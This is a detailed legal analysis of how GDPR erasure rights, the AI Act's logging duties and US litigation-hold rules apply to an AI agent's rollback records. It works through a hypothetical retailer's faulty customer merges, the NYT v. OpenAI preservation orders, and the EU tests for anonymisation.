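The amended Act's new Article 4a requires both deletion and record-keeping. Under strict conditions, it lets companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in an AI system. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, but keep a written explanation of why they needed it. These duties don't conflict, because an auditor can read the explanation without seeing anyone's ethnic origin.

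So both laws let a company keep a log, but they can conflict over how much it contains. A provider worried about the AI Act will want to record everything the agent read, in case it later proves relevant to a risk. The GDPR allows the provider to keep only the personal data that the log's purpose requires, and until logging standards exist, the provider has to decide what that includes. The conflict is much harder to resolve if a company stores events and full text in the same file, because it then can't erase the text without damaging the log it has to keep.

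### Retention periods compared

| Rule | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Event logs of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | At least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Listed records of US securities firms; electronic systems must prevent changes or allow re-creation of the original | At least three or six years for most records |
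| FDA, 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Changes to electronic records that FDA rules require, with earlier entries still visible | At least as long as the record itself; for drug batches, generally at least one year after expiry |
| German tax code | Bookkeeping, with the original content still ascertainable | Generally ten years for books and eight for invoices |
| CNIL recommendation (2021) | Logs of access to personal data and of changes to them | Normally six months to one year |
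| Italian guidance (2024) | Metadata of employees' email | Normally no more than 21 days |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | All personal data, including before-images and logs | No fixed period; only as long as the purpose requires |

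## What must be kept once a lawsuit is expected?

A company that expects a lawsuit in a US court must stop deleting data that could be evidence in it. The duty covers only that data, and the GDPR's exception for legal claims usually allows the company to keep it. On day 25 the retailer must save the before-images that are relevant to the customer's claim. It can let most of the others expire, and it will rarely have a reason to keep Ana's.

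Suppose Ellen, a customer in Ohio, sues the retailer in federal court. The agent had merged her record with her former husband's because they once shared a surname and an address. The retailer then sent him an order confirmation showing her new address, which she had kept secret from him, and she had to move.

### When the duty begins

Scheindlin (2003), a federal judge in New York, set out the duty to preserve evidence in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, and lawyers still quote her account. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, made an official complaint in August 2001 and sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination in February 2002. Scheindlin held that the bank's duty began earlier, in April 2001, because by then almost everyone associated with Zubulake at the bank recognised that she might sue. Staff were marking emails about her as confidential legal communications even though no lawyer received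 them. The duty would not normally have bound the whole firm if only one or two employees had thought she might sue.

The committee that drafted the current federal rule on lost data takes a similar view in its official note, which EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces. The committee asks courts to consider how much notice a company had that a lawsuit was likely and that the data would be relevant, and warns them not to judge this with hindsight.

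The retailer's duty to keep records begins on day 25 at the latest, but it may begin earlier. Finding 4,000 bad merges on day 20 doesn't by itself mean that the retailer expects a lawsuit, since most customers with a wrong address will just want it corrected. If Ellen's lawyer sent a letter on day 21, the retailer would then expect a lawsuit, and the duty would begin that day.

The exact date matters because the retailer reverses the merge in the meantime. The before-images show which details belonged to Ellen and which to her former husband, but only the faulty merged record shows how the agent combined them. Restoring the old values overwrites that record. Spoliation, the improper loss of evidence, includes significant alteration as well as destruction. If the retailer already expects a lawsuit, it should copy the faulty record before correcting it, and it can't delete the relevant before-images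 as soon as the repair is done.

### What the company must keep

According to Scheindlin, a company must keep unique, relevant evidence that might be useful to its opponent. This includes relevant documents that exist when the duty begins and any that the company creates later, but not multiple identical copies. The company does not have to keep every document, email and backup tape, which she thought would cripple large corporations. The duty extends to the "key players", meaning the employees likely to have relevant information. At the retailer, these would include the employee who started the merge job and the people who configured and checked the agent.

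The company can choose how to preserve the evidence. The drafting committee accepts a cheaper method if it is substantially as effective as more expensive ones, so the retailer can copy the relevant before-images to a separate, locked store instead of freezing its entire undo store.

An organisation must stop its systems from deleting relevant data as well as tell staff about a hold. In August 2001 UBS told its employees to keep relevant documents, but its lawyers didn't tell the technical staff to stop reusing backup tapes until a year later. Six tapes and part of a seventh went missing. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's survey of recent cases, cites a 2024 Delaware decision that an organisation must also suspend or change its routine deletion and make sure that people understand and follow the hold. Suspending or changing deletion is the most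 important step for before-images, because a scheduled program deletes them whether or not anyone has read the notice.

### When a court can penalise the loss

Rule 37(e) of the federal rules of civil procedure applies only if three things are true:

1. The company should have preserved the data because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one.
2. It lost the data because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them.
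3. Nobody can restore the data or replace them through further discovery.

If the loss then harms another party's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing data or excluding a piece of evidence that the data could have contradicted. The court may impose the most severe penalties only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of the data. It may then presume that the data were unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, dismiss the case, or give judgment against the company without a trial.

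This higher bar dates from 2015. Before then, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a company's negligence could justify telling the jury to assume that lost evidence would have hurt the company's case. Negligence could be enough in Scheindlin's court, but she refused Zubulake's request for that instruction because Zubulake hadn't shown that the lost emails would have supported her claims. UBS only had to pay for some witnesses to be questioned again. In a later ruling in 2004, the court sanctioned UBS for failing to preserve relevant emails after its lawyers had adequately warned it.

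Suppose nobody at the retailer stops the deletion job, and it deletes Ellen's before-image on day 30. The court would first look for a substitute, such as an old order confirmation with her email and postal addresses. If Ellen has one, the court should take no further measures. If no substitute exists and the loss weakens her case, the court might let her tell the jury that the retailer had the original record and deleted it. The worst penalties would not apply, because forgetting to change a setting is careless but isn't an attempt to hide evidence.

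The rule doesn't apply to data that a company deleted before the duty began. A company that breaks some other record-keeping rule has not automatically failed in this duty. If the retailer had deleted its before-images after 15 days, despite its own 30-day policy, that alone would not prove that it had failed in its duty to Ellen. The rule also doesn't affect any separate claim for lost evidence that state law allows.

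### Backup tapes and the undo store

Some of Zubulake's evidence was on backup tapes, and UBS estimated that restoring the emails would cost about $175,000, not counting lawyers' time. According to K&L Gates' *Zubulake I*, the court had earlier held that the burden of producing data depends mainly on whether the company keeps them in an accessible format. Scheindlin's later ruling applied the same distinction to preservation. A company may normally keep reusing tapes kept only for disaster recovery, but a litigation hold probably covers tapes it actively uses to look up information.

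Her one exception was that a company must keep the tapes it can identify as holding key players' documents if the information isn't available elsewhere. This could affect the retailer if it had lost Ellen's before-image by day 25. The last nightly backup from before the merge would contain her original record and would still exist for about four more days. The retailer could restore that backup on an isolated machine, copy out the records of Ellen and her former husband, and let the backup expire as planned, so it would not have to keep the whole customer database for the length of the lawsuit.

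The federal rules have drawn a related distinction since 2006. Under Rule 26(b)(2)(B), a company need not hand over data from sources that are "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost", but the court can still order it to do so if the other side shows good cause. *The Two-Tier Discovery Provision of Rule 26(b)(2)(B)* (Hirt, 2007) calls this a two-tier system. In a 2012 case summarised by K&L Gates, Home Depot proved that restoring its disaster recovery tapes would be extraordinarily expensive. The plaintiff hadn't substantiated her claim that the emails on them would be important, so the court didn't make Home Depot restore them.

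This rule limits only what a company must hand over. According to the official commentary on the 2006 change, identifying a source as inaccessible doesn't end the duty to preserve it.

An easily searched undo store counts as accessible under both tests, because staff use it routinely and can find a single before-image quickly. That makes it hard for the retailer to justify delaying Ana's erasure, or to tell Ellen's lawyers that finding her record would be too expensive. But the retailer can separate the two customers' data more easily than it could on a tape.

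Snapshots that an agent can restore immediately would probably count as accessible too. The retailer need not keep a snapshot that only duplicates the before-images. But a snapshot that includes the agent's memory could be unique evidence, because it might show what the agent had read before it merged the records. The retailer did nothing wrong if it deleted its snapshots when the job finished on day 0, before anyone expected a lawsuit.

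### AI prompts and logs as evidence

Courts have begun to rule on similar records from chatbots. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) concludes from recent decisions that relevant prompts, outputs and activity logs are open to discovery. Kilpatrick found no court that had set a special standard for preserving them. None of the rulings it surveys concerned an agent's before-images, but the same general rules would apply.

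The closest example of a hold failing because of an automatic setting comes from the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The two companies demanded every prompt and answer from an internal tool through which the newspaper's staff used OpenAI's models. The newspaper's lawyers had ordered a hold, but the employee responsible believed the system already kept the logs for a year. The system deleted them after 90 days, and about five months of logs were missing.

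The newspaper avoided a penalty because the logs were irrelevant. In *Opinion & Order re NYT ChatExplorer Logs*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) held that the case was about the defendants' use of the newspaper's articles, not its employees' use of AI, so she saw no issue under Rule 37(e). She added that producing the logs would have been disproportionate even if they had been relevant. Lawyers would have had to check more than 80,000 entries for confidential material, which at one minute each would take about 1,333 hours and cost around $1 million.

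The retailer can't count on the same result. Ellen's lawsuit is about what the retailer's agent did to customer records, so the log of her merge is plainly relevant. But a demand for records of everything the agent has ever done would face Wang's objections, and it would involve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the case.

The retailer's investigation will create further records. Courts protect some material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, and in 2024 a Californian court extended this protection to prompts that lawyers had written to test ChatGPT. But in October 2025 a New York court refused to protect a spreadsheet of employees' prompts and outputs. The spreadsheet contained no legal advice, though the company said its lawyers had asked for it. If an engineer at the retailer asks a chatbot on day 26 why the agent merged Ellen's record, the exchange may therefore end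 up in court.

A company can also lose the protection by relying on the work. In December 2025 a court held that music publishers suing the AI company Anthropic had given up protection for some of their AI prompts, because they planned to have witnesses testify about the investigation that produced the prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court in a lawsuit against Shell ordered an environmental group to hand over the prompts its expert witness had used to narrow down a set of documents. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the court reasoned that the prompts were part of the expert's method, which the other side is entitled to examine. The group objected, and by early June the district court had suspended the order while it considered the objection.

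### What EU law allows a company to keep for a lawsuit

Article 17(3)(e), the GDPR's exception for legal claims, isn't limited to EU or member state law, so it can arguably cover a lawsuit in Ohio.

Article 49, which permits some transfers of data out of the EU, uses the same wording on legal claims. In its 2018 guidelines on that article, the EDPB accepts that the wording can cover formal pre-trial discovery in another country, but not the mere possibility of future proceedings. It would be odd if a company could send data to a US court for a legal claim but had to erase the data before the court requested them.

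The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the EDPB, had made a similar distinction in 2009 in WP158, a working document on US discovery. It was applying the directive that the GDPR later replaced. The group held that the mere possibility of a US lawsuit doesn't give a company a legal ground to keep personal data indefinitely. If a particular lawsuit was under way or imminent, however, the company should keep the relevant data until the case and any appeal were over. Hogan Lovells (2009) notes that such documents aren't binding but often become the standard for companies in practice. The Italian regulator took the same approach in the Selectra case.

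The US and EU positions are close but differ on timing and scope. UBS had to preserve evidence ten months before Zubulake sued, when a European regulator might not yet have considered her lawsuit imminent. US law also covers data that the opponent is reasonably likely to request, while the GDPR allows a company to keep only what is necessary for the claim. A US judge could therefore expect a company to keep relevant data that a European regulator would not consider necessary.

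A company can narrow the second gap by sorting the data before sending them. As Hunton explains, WP158 suggests filtering personal data before they leave Europe, with the help of a trusted third party if necessary. It also calls for general notice in advance that the company may process data for litigation, and for further notice if the company produces the data in court.

The retailer needs a legal basis for the hold as well as an exception from erasure. Like the New York broker, it would normally rely on legitimate interests, here its interest in defending itself. A customer can object, but Article 21 allows the retailer to continue processing the data if they are needed for legal claims.

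### When a US court orders disclosure

Keeping data in Europe for a lawsuit is simpler than handing it over. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a non-EU court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer in place, so a company may still be able to comply voluntarily.

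The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) set out a two-step test for transferring personal data in response to a foreign order. The company needs a legal basis under Article 6 and a ground for the transfer under the GDPR's chapter on transfers, and the order itself provides neither. Without a suitable international agreement, the company may be able to use its legitimate interests as the legal basis in exceptional cases, and Article 49's provision for legal claims as the ground for the transfer. The EDPB interprets that provision narrowly and expects companies to use it mainly for occasional transfers. Sending a single customer's before-image would fit the provision much better than regularly exporting the undo store.

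Article 48 applies when the court addresses its order to a company in the EU. If the retailer is a US company whose European subsidiary holds the data, the article does not cover an order to the parent. The subsidiary still has to pass the two-step test before it sends anything to its parent. A cloud company that receives an order as the retailer's processor must normally tell the retailer without undue delay and follow the retailer's instructions.

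A US court may insist on disclosure anyway. In a 1987 case about an aircraft made by two French state-owned companies, including Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't remove a US court's power to order it. The court should instead consider:

- how important the data are to the lawsuit;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
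- whether the other side can get the information in another way;
- how far refusal would harm important US interests, or disclosure those of the foreign country.

Ana's old address would score poorly on nearly all of these in Ellen's lawsuit. It originated in Europe and has no apparent connection with what happened to Ellen. The agent's settings are important to the claim and contain little personal data, so the result could be different for them if the retailer's engineers keep them in Europe.

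### Whether a privacy law excuses deletion

A company can rarely excuse the loss of evidence by citing a privacy law, because these laws usually have exceptions for data needed in lawsuits. If the retailer deletes the before-image containing Ellen's former husband's data after she sues, it can't tell the court that the GDPR forced it to. Even if the GDPR applied to his data, Article 17(3)(e) would have let the retailer keep what the case required.

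California's law leads to the same result. Under section 1798.145 of the California Consumer Privacy Act, the Act's duties do not restrict a business's ability to comply with the law or a court order, or to exercise or defend legal claims. If a Californian asks a business to delete a record that is evidence, the business can refuse. It must explain why, delete any data that the exception doesn't cover, and use what it keeps only for the purpose that justified keeping it.

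The hard case is data that a US court might consider relevant but that the GDPR exception doesn't clearly cover. The retailer should raise this with the court or the other side before deleting any of it. The drafting committee recommends promptly seeking a judge's guidance when the parties can't agree about preservation. Waiting briefly for an answer would be easier to justify under the GDPR's ban on undue delay than keeping the data for the whole lawsuit. If the retailer had already deleted the data to comply with an erasure request, a court would find it hard to conclude that the retailer intended to deprive Ellen of evidence, but the court could still order measures to repair any harm to her case.

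### Which before-images to set aside on day 25

The retailer has five days before the copies expire, so it should first stop the deletion job for the whole merge. This gives staff time to sort the copies, which should take days, not months. Someone must also check the actual settings, including those at the cloud company, to avoid repeating the newspaper's mistake. For Ellen's own claim, the retailer should then move the following to a locked store:

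- the before-images of her record and her former husband's;
- the faulty merged record, if the retailer saved it before the repair;
- the audit log entries and the agent's instructions and settings for the job;
- the order confirmation and what staff wrote about the error.

Whether the retailer needs to keep other customers' before-images depends on what Ellen alleges. If she claims only that the retailer exposed her address, those copies add little. If she argues that the retailer should have known its agent was unreliable, the pattern of errors becomes important, and both sides could agree on a sample of faulty merges from US customers. If she sues on behalf of all affected US customers, the retailer must keep many more copies, but it still has no obvious reason to keep those of customers in Europe.

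Ana's before-image should no longer exist. If the retailer deleted it on day 10, before it expected any lawsuit, Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to the deletion. If the retailer wrongly left it to expire on day 30, Ellen's lawsuit doesn't create a new reason to keep it. The retailer should delete it and record the date of Ana's request and why her data are irrelevant to the case. Without that record, Ellen's lawyers might later suspect the retailer of removing evidence.

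The answer would change if the agent had merged Ana's record with Ellen's. Ana's old details might then be necessary to show whose data the agent mixed up and who received them. The retailer could keep the relevant fields under Article 17(3)(e), but it would have to prevent their use for anything else and delete them when the lawsuit and any appeal ended. It would also have to tell Ana by about day 40 why it had refused part of her request.

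In the ordinary case, the retailer can also let the last closed backup with Ana's data expire on day 40, as it promised. The evidence for Ellen's claim is already in the locked store, so the hold doesn't require the retailer to keep the nightly backups longer than planned.

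## What did the order to keep deleted ChatGPT logs decide?

From May to September 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The order decided only that OpenAI had to preserve the data while the parties argued about it. The parties negotiated an end to the order before any court ruled on whether keeping so much data was proportionate, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's written orders do not examine European law.

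The order came in the same lawsuit in which the New York Times was not penalized for losing five months of its own AI logs. It concerned the newspaper's demand for OpenAI's logs.

### Why the publishers wanted deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for users. ChatGPT's output logs are evidence on the second claim because they record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered.

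OpenAI normally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, deletes their account or, if it is a "temporary chat", closes it. OpenAI then purges the conversation from its systems within 30 days. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), quote a hearing transcript in which OpenAI says it keeps even data marked for deletion that long "so that we can go back". The deleted chats were therefore in something like an undo window when the court intervened.

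In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted and, if not, what legal reason prevented it. OpenAI objected to a blanket demand and mentioned privacy laws around the world. The publishers renewed their request in May, arguing that the volume of deleted chats was significant. By then, OpenAI had still not told Wang whether it would set those chats aside voluntarily.

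Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". It applied from that day until further notice, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. It couldn't restore chats OpenAI had already purged.

The publishers argued that deletions could bias a sample of the chats. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations, too many to read, so both sides expected to study a sample. A sample of the surviving chats would be representative only if the deleted ones were similar. Suppose 100 chats in a million reproduce a news article, and users delete 60 of those 100 but only a tenth of all other chats. A sample of the remaining chats would suggest a rate of about 44 in a million, less than half the true rate.

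Wang had described a hypothetical user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence.

### OpenAI's objections

Two days later, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. Wang's second *Order* (2025), on 16 May, denied the request but allowed OpenAI to ask again. She described relevance and proportionality as open questions to be discussed at a hearing on 27 May. She also encouraged both sides to propose limits or a way to test whether deleted chats differed from retained ones.

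In its brief for that hearing, OpenAI (2025) argued that people tell ChatGPT about their finances, relationships and business plans, and had relied on being able to delete what they wrote. It also said that keeping everything would require new infrastructure. Its main argument was that the publishers had no evidence that anyone except themselves had used ChatGPT to obtain their articles, or that people who did so deleted more chats than others. OpenAI said the publishers themselves estimated that only 0.006% of the data might be relevant.

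That percentage supports both sides' arguments. It implies that more than 99.99% of the chats OpenAI had to keep were irrelevant to the case. But 0.006% of ten billion conversations is still 600,000, which could matter a great deal in a copyright claim.

OpenAI offered to keep the future chats of any account that the publishers could link to relevant outputs. It also offered two anonymised random samples, one of the chats it ordinarily kept and one that included chats due for deletion. In the example above, the samples would contain about 44 and 100 reproduced articles per million chats. The samples would have to be large. With 100,000 chats in each, the expected counts would be about four and ten, and much of that difference could be due to chance. The package would have ended the preservation order, but the publishers rejected it. According to OpenAI, Wang endorsed the sampling idea on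 27 May but kept the order in force while the two sides worked on it.

OpenAI (2025) then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It also argued that the fear of users deleting logs to hide what they had done made no sense for its API, which other companies use to build its models into their software. API customers could not choose individual logs to delete, because those logs expired after 30 days under a standard policy. Wang had still refused to exempt them.

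Stein could overturn the order only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. He rejected the objection at a hearing on 26 June. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Stein accepted that Wang could reasonably suspect that deleted chats differed from surviving ones, but he did not find that they did.

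### Which data the order left out

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT Enterprise, and Wang confirmed the Enterprise exclusion on 27 May.

The order also had no effect on businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. A company that wants to be able to undo its agent's actions has to store something, but it can store less and for a shorter time. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all these data.

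OpenAI said it stored the preserved chats in a separate, secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations.

### The negotiated end and the European exclusion

The two sides agreed to end the general duty in October. Wang's court approved their terms on 9 October in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025):

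- OpenAI no longer had to set aside newly deleted chats, with effect from 26 September.
- It had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from requests made within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK.
- It had to go on keeping the chats of accounts associated with nearly 90 listed internet domains, wherever the requests came from.
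- Both sides' duties under Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic data, stayed as they were.

The European exclusion depends on where the user was during the chat. If a Parisian used ChatGPT on a trip to New York and deleted the chat, OpenAI still had to keep it. The exclusion also doesn't protect accounts on the domain list, which includes two addresses ending in .co.uk and two in .es.

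In Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the law firm Duane Morris attributes the exclusion to privacy compliance. That is probably the reason, but the parties gave none in the stipulation, and the court did not rule that European law required the exclusion.

It remains unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully keep Europeans' deleted chats between May and October. When asked publicly whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI replied only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations doesn't cover a US order. Its exception for legal claims covers only necessary data, and OpenAI was arguing that nearly all of the data were irrelevant. The publishers could answer that nobody can check whether deleted chats differ from the rest without having them, but a random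 sample would probably have been enough. Article 48 of the GDPR doesn't settle the matter either, because the order required OpenAI only to keep the data, not to hand them over.

The news site Dataconomy reports that Stein rejected an argument based on the GDPR because OpenAI's terms of service allow it to keep data for legal requirements. If that was his reasoning, it would do little to persuade a European regulator, since a company can't add an exception to the right to erasure through its own terms.

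OpenAI said in October that it still held a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. The set probably begins in April because, when the court issued the order on 13 May, OpenAI still had chats that users had deleted in the previous 30 days.

### The 20 million chats

The next dispute was about handing over logs, a separate step from keeping them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The conversations all predate the order, so the sample was not drawn from the chats deleted and locked away in 2025.

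The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, and Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. Users' names would be removed, and a court order would limit who could see the chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang found in December that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk despite these protections. The publishers had called the privacy argument a "pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

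Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning applies less well to deleted chats than to ordinary logs, because OpenAI would normally have purged the deleted chats.

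OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of roughly 950 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January.

Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had assembled for its own tests. Digi, the Hungarian telecoms company, was fined partly because of a forgotten test copy. OpenAI's test copies caused a different problem by giving the other side more evidence to demand.

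### The dispute over lost logs

Whether OpenAI obeyed the May order is still in dispute. Wang herself remarked in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about its compliance. On 9 July the publishers asked the court to penalise the company. They allege that it:

- deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, and continued after the order;
- destroyed virtually all of its API logs;
- compressed tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable;
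- replaced more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduces their articles, and to tell the jury about the deletions. They also want to recover their legal costs. They say testimony by OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, shows the company took no steps to comply, but his key answers are blacked out in the public version of the motion.

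OpenAI told Stein in June 2025 that it was preserving the text of consumer and API conversations from then on. In August 2026 it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion.

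The dates of the deletions could matter because OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, more than two months after the general duty to set chats aside had ended. Deleting a selected chat in August would look like a breach of the order. For a deletion in November, the publishers would have to rely on the ordinary duty to preserve evidence, which the October agreement left in place.

### How far the case applies to rollback records

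After this case, the retailer has good reason to expect that a US judge could stop it from deleting before-images, even if customers have asked for erasure. Maatman and colleagues conclude that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting potential evidence. That describes Wang's approach fairly, but it is less reliable as a prediction about other courts, because she was managing evidence in a single case and her orders don't bind other judges.

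A court also has less reason to issue such a broad order for before-images. Nobody could tell in advance which of OpenAI's deleted chats contained news articles, but the retailer can list the records its agent merged and find Ellen's among them. Before-images also normally expire by date rather than being deleted to hide something, though Wang refused to exempt the API logs, which expired by date too.

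Early deletion could still make the surviving copies unrepresentative. If the retailer deletes each before-image once the customer confirms the new address, the remaining copies will contain an unusually high share of faulty merges, and Ellen's lawyers could use them to make the agent look worse than it is. Customers angry about a merge may also be more likely to ask for erasure, which would make the agent look better than it is. The retailer can allow for both effects by recording, without names, how many copies from each job it deleted early and why.

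The retailer should also be ready to answer the question that OpenAI left unanswered in January 2025, because Wang cited OpenAI's failure to answer as part of her reason for the order. If the retailer labels each before-image with the merge job and the customer's region, it can tell a judge on day 26 exactly what it can set aside and what it proposes to leave out. OpenAI's agreement shows that sorting by region can be part of a workable compromise.

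An order as broad as Wang's would cause the most trouble with Ana's data. By day 26, her data exist only in the closed nightly backups, and the retailer has told her that the last copy will be gone on day 40. If the court ordered the retailer to keep everything it would otherwise delete, it would have to keep those backups past that date. The retailer should immediately ask the court to exclude them, since they add nothing to the evidence it has already saved for Ellen's claim. Until the judge decides, it should keep the backups closed and tell Ana that her data may not be gone by day 40.

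## When does encrypted, hashed or renamed data count as deleted?

If the retailer had encrypted Ana's data under a key used only for her, it could make the data unreadable without editing the backups by destroying every copy of that key on day 10. An order to keep the nightly backups past day 40 would then do her little harm. Whether this counts as deletion depends on whether anyone could still link the remaining data to her. Replacing her name with a code isn't enough. Destroying the key probably is, if no other copy of the key or the readable data survives, though the EDPB has not said so explicitly.

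### Can anyone still identify the person?

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data protection law doesn't cover anonymous information, which includes personal data altered so that the person is no longer identifiable. A person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use some means of identifying them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Pseudonymised data are not anonymous as long as someone could link them to a person using information kept separately.

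The leading judgment on the test is the Court of Justice of the EU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU body that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB asked shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments. The SRB gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could use the codes to find out who had written each comment. Some writers complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

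The court held that such data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could still link each one to its writer. For Deloitte they might not be, but only if Deloitte could neither lift the safeguards nor identify the writers in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. A means of identification doesn't count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, for example because it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

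The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the data. In *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back. The dispute arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets the principles shared by that regulation and the GDPR in the same way.

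The retailer is in the same position as the SRB. If it replaces "Ana" with "customer X71" in the before-image and keeps a list showing who X71 is, the before-image is still Ana's personal data. The retailer's cloud company can't treat the copy as anonymous either, even if it never sees the list. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a processor must judge data from the controller's perspective. Otherwise a controller could escape the GDPR by outsourcing its storage.

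The EDPB adopted those guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The definition of personal data is under negotiation in the Digital Omnibus but hasn't changed. EDRi, a digital rights group, objects in its commentary *When data relate to us* that the European Commission's original proposal would make the definition depend on a controller's own technical ability to identify people. EDRi fears that companies could then escape the law by saying that they can't identify anyone. White reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition. The outcome matters less for before-images than for data that a company shares with others, because a retailer that holds the list or the key can identify its customers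 under either definition.

### Masked and renamed records

The EDPB's report on the 2025 enforcement exercise describes it as common for companies to respond to an erasure request by trying to anonymise the data instead of deleting them. Some controllers want to keep the data for statistics, and others may believe that anonymising is easier in their systems than deleting. Several authorities found controllers that had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Some mid-sized controllers used strong methods, while some large ones used weak masking.

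The EDPB proposes three criteria for checking whether data are anonymous:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific about a person that they couldn't have learned from general knowledge.

Data that meet all three are safely anonymous. If they fail one, the company has to examine whether somebody could use the weakness in practice to identify a person.

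Suppose the retailer removes Ana's name and customer number from her before-image but leaves her old street address, her date of birth and the time of the merge. No other customer has that combination, so the record fails the first criterion. It also fails the second, because a delivery company's records or an old mailing list would connect the address and date of birth to her name. The retailer has those records itself, so the risk isn't just theoretical.

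Statistics are safer. If the retailer keeps only the fact that 4,000 of 60,000 merges were wrong, nobody can learn anything about Ana from it. But statistics about small groups can reveal facts about one person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000, and an internal report gives the total for a team of five of them as €480,000. Anyone who has both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, a tally of faulty merges by village would identify a customer who is the only one in her village.

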